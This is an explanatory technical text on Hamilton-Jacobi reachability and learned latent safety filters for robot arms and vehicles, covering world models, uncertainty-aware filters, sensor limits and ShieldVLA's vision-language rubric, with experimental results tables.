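Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. It starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is positive when the state s is safe and negative when s is a failure. For a keep-out rule, ℓ can be the spare clearance. The method then computes the best achievable worst future margin:

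V(s) = max over policies ( min over future times t of ℓ(sₜ) )

The minimum is the value at the worst moment of a motion, and the maximum is taken over policies to find the one whose worst moment is least bad. If V is negative, every possible motion leads to failure, even if nothing has failed yet.

The gripper from the earlier margin example moves at 0.5 m/s and needs 5 cm to brake. If it is 4 cm from a wall, ℓ is 4 cm but V is −1 cm. For a straight approach like this one, V equals the barrier that subtracts the stopping distance from the clearance.

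Software can compute V by working backwards from failures, with s′ for the state that action a leads to:

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) )

Suppose an arm is holding an open bag of sweets half tipped, and ℓ is 0.4 in this state. If the arm lowers the bag, it reaches a state with ℓ = 0.6 that it can hold indefinitely. If it keeps lifting, the sweets begin to slide. Nothing has fallen yet, so ℓ is still positive, at 0.2, but every action from there ends in a spill, where ℓ is −0.5. The sliding state therefore has V = min(0.2, −0.5) = −0.5, and the half-tipped state has V = min(0.4, max(0.6, −0.5)) = 0.4. A filter would let the arm lower the bag but not lift it further.

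An exact solution usually requires a grid over all possible states. With ten values for each joint angle and each joint speed, a seven-joint arm would need 10¹⁴ cells, before adding any variables for the sweets. For larger problems, researchers approximate V with a neural network and solve a discounted equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) )

A discount factor γ below 1 guarantees a single solution, but it also makes distant failures look less serious. If ℓ stays at 0.2 until an unavoidable spill drops it to −0.5, then with γ = 0.9 the state looks safe 12 or more steps before the spill. With γ = 0.9999, the state already looks unsafe more than 12,000 steps before the spill.

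### Learning the margin from images

A latent safety filter solves the discounted equation inside a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. Nobody has to list the variables. The method of Nakamura and colleagues works as follows:

1. People record the robot's camera images and actions, including some failures, and label the images that show a failure.
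2. An encoder learns to compress each set of images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to be positive for safe images and negative for failures.
4. Starting from recorded situations, a reinforcement learning program tries out actions inside the world model. It learns V and a safety policy that keeps V as high as possible, without causing any more real failures.
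5. At run time, the filter predicts the state that the next command would lead to. If V there is above a small threshold, the command goes through. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

Unlike a barrier filter, this one replaces the whole command instead of adjusting it, which can disrupt the task more.

The researchers first tested the idea on a simulated car steering around an obstacle, because they could compute the exact answer for that problem. The filter, which used camera images and the car's heading, avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which escape was possible. A learned filter that knew the car's exact state did so from 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the camera-based filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

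In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a keep-out zone around them would have made the task much harder. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they lay flat at step 28.

The table gives results from 50 starting positions. The comparison filter used the same world model but estimated the risk of a future violation, much as Lee and colleagues' safety critic does.

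| Filter | Safe success | A red block fell | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 in 50 attempts, though the difference could be due to chance. More strikingly, it left no task unfinished, whereas a small change to the competing method's threshold stopped most tasks.

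The third test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random motion, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers wanted a policy that would reliably make mistakes, so they trained one on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. The worst filtered spill lost 24% of the bag, while the unfiltered policy often lost about 85%. A second policy, trained on safe lifts, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with good behaviour.

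A person steering the arm could lift the bag freely by its open end. The filter slowed sideways swings and blocked a sharp pull from the closed end. These distinctions depend on how the arm holds and moves the bag, so the distance between the arm and the table would not capture them.

The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model had not learned how they move.

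### When the world model is wrong

A latent filter can only protect against outcomes that its world model can predict. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered one of the dangerous areas. When the model predicted what would happen there, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so driving in appeared harmless.

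Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures too. Several small networks learn to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u indicates how little the world model knows about an action. The margin becomes:

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

It turns negative when the classifier detects a failure or the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε. The constant κ sets how heavily unfamiliarity counts. The disagreement measure excludes randomness that all the networks predict, since the outcome of a familiar action can also vary.

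In a simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings. Each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
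| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe, both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Both, with randomness counted as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Learning from failures and avoiding the unfamiliar helped about equally, and together they halved the failure rate to one attempt in five. However, the combined filter overrode more than a third of the policy's actions. The filter in the last row failed slightly less often, mainly because it left tasks unfinished.

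Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to choose a threshold with a known error rate. The guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses a danger. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated ε and 43% when ε was raised by 0.3.

They also trained the filter for a real arm playing Jenga, using 720 recordings, including 90 in which the tower fell. When they replayed 50 motions that had toppled the tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original latent filter.

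Later work addresses the same weakness. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the camera then shows and makes the filter more cautious as the errors grow, so the filter can adapt only after a prediction has gone wrong. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead perturbs the predictions during training, so that the filter learns to cope with errors in advance. Its world model for a manipulation task was trained on about 3,000 recordings, which again included failures.

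*AnySafe* (2025) addresses a different limitation, the original filter's need for retraining for every new kind of failure. The user provides an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter adjusts at run time, but the world model must still be able to predict that outcome.

All these methods need enough recorded experience of the relevant kind. Spilling sweets 150 times to collect it does little harm, but engineers can't pour hot coffee over people. For injuries, they would have to rely on simulations or on substitutes such as cold water and a dummy.

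### Failures the camera cannot see

More recordings do not help if the images look the same before a safe outcome and an unsafe one. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with an arm that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and a colour camera, but in only 3 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

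The researchers then measured how much information about safety each camera's images contain. A simple classifier using the encoded colour images had an accuracy of 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally. Its raw accuracy was 87%, but most images were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would also score well. By another measure, the colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while the infrared images removed 80%.

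An infrared camera can help even if the robot has it only during training. In a third version, the world model received colour images but was trained to predict the infrared ones as well. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it could not measure the temperature, so it often stepped in much earlier than necessary.

A second experiment used an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The colour camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether one was coming. For over half of the motions that caused a full bottle to spill, the world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. When the robot also had a touch sensor on its finger, this happened only once in 50 trials.

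Kim and colleagues compensated by lowering the level of predicted risk that triggers the filter, using 50 recorded spills to set the threshold. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one for each set of sensors.

| Sensors | Spilled from the full bottle | Allowed to tip the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

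The adjustment made the two equally safe, but the robot without touch had to treat nearly every bottle as full.

A filter that cannot determine how full the cup is must either risk a spill or treat every cup as full to the brim. An engineer who models the fill level as an explicit variable can at least track its uncertainty. A learned latent state may omit the variable entirely, and nothing in the filter would reveal the omission.

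Adding a sensor is not always enough, because the encoder also has to preserve what the sensor shows. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe situation can have the same latent state, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. It compares using the safety labels in a classifier added to a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, and in a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

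Detecting a danger that depends on the order of events requires memory. The world model for the Skittles bag takes the last three frames as input, or about 0.2 s, so it would have no record of whether the arm washed the knife a minute ago. Other world models carry information forward for longer, but none of these experiments tested steps done in the wrong order, or a bag that tears.

### Scoring images against a rubric

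A latent filter needs labels for individual images. *ShieldVLA* has a vision-language model produce them, and needs only one label per episode from elsewhere, namely whether anything unsafe happened. It uses the scores to train a VLA policy:

1. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B scores each image on several items, such as "How close is the nearest obstacle?", usually from 0 for no danger to 1 for severe danger.
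2. The software multiplies each score by a weight from 1 to 5 and adds them up to get a severity ρ.
3. It fits two numbers, a and b, to the episode labels and uses −(aρ + b) as the margin ℓ. Every image from an unsafe episode counts as unsafe in this step, including those from long before the accident.
4. A critic network learns from the discounted reachability equation whether the robot can still stay safe after a given action.
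5. Where the critic judges the policy's action safe, training improves only the task reward. Elsewhere, it improves only safety.

SafeVLA's multiplier, by contrast, weighs reward against cost in every state. After training, the ShieldVLA policy runs without the critic or any other filter to check its commands.

The table compares the two methods in five simulated environments. Success means reaching the goal without a violation.

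| Environment | SafeVLA, success | ShieldVLA, success | SafeVLA, cost | ShieldVLA, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The paper reports that success rose by 13 percentage points on average and that cost fell by 57%. The first figure agrees with the table, but the table's average cost reduction is only about 47%. The 57% figure would be right if the car's cost were zero, as the text states, instead of the table's 1.30. The Franka costs are also hard to interpret, because SafeVLA's average cost is 13.4 even though touching the cylinder ends the episode.

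For the car, where the true distance to the obstacle was available, using it instead of the image scores raised success from 32% to 38% and lowered the cost from 1.30 to 1.13. The image scores were therefore a fairly good substitute for a measured distance, at least in a simple scene viewed from above.

A second comparison kept everything else the same but replaced the scores with a signal that only recorded collisions:

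| Environment | Collisions only, success | Rubric, success | Collisions only, cost | Rubric, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

For the wheeled robot and the Franka arm, the rubric raised success but more than doubled the cost, so it made the policy less cautious. It reduced the cost only in the household tasks, and in the fetching task it also lowered success.

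The third comparison kept the rubric and the critic but applied the critic as a penalty in every state. On the wheeled robot, success fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. Separating the two goals seems to matter more for success than for safety, though this comparison covers only one environment.

The severity scores for single images are weak. An image from an unsafe household episode scores higher than one from a safe episode only 54.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is partly because many images from unsafe episodes show nothing dangerous. The model's prompt may add to the problem, since it includes a statement that the simulator has detected a violation, even when the image is ordinary.

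Most of the rubric still concerns nearby obstacles:

| Environment | Rubric items | Items about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Car and wheeled robot | Proximity, heading, contact, hidden obstacles, room to manoeuvre | None |
| Household robot | Tight corners, dangerous objects, blind spots, fragile objects, precarious objects | Fragile objects, precarious objects |
| Franka arm | Proximity to the cylinder, overlap with it | None |

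The item on precarious objects applies to anything the robot has destabilised, even indirectly, so it could cover the vase on the cloth. To find missing items, the researchers gave a larger vision-language model pairs of images that the rubric had ranked in the wrong order. This produced four suggested additions, all geometric, across two environments: overlap with an obstacle, closeness to an obstacle's edge, a blocked path and closeness to the nearest obstacle.

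Each rubric item must also be scorable from a single image, so adding items would still not let the robot determine whether the knife is clean, how hard the bag is pulling or how fast the cup is turning.
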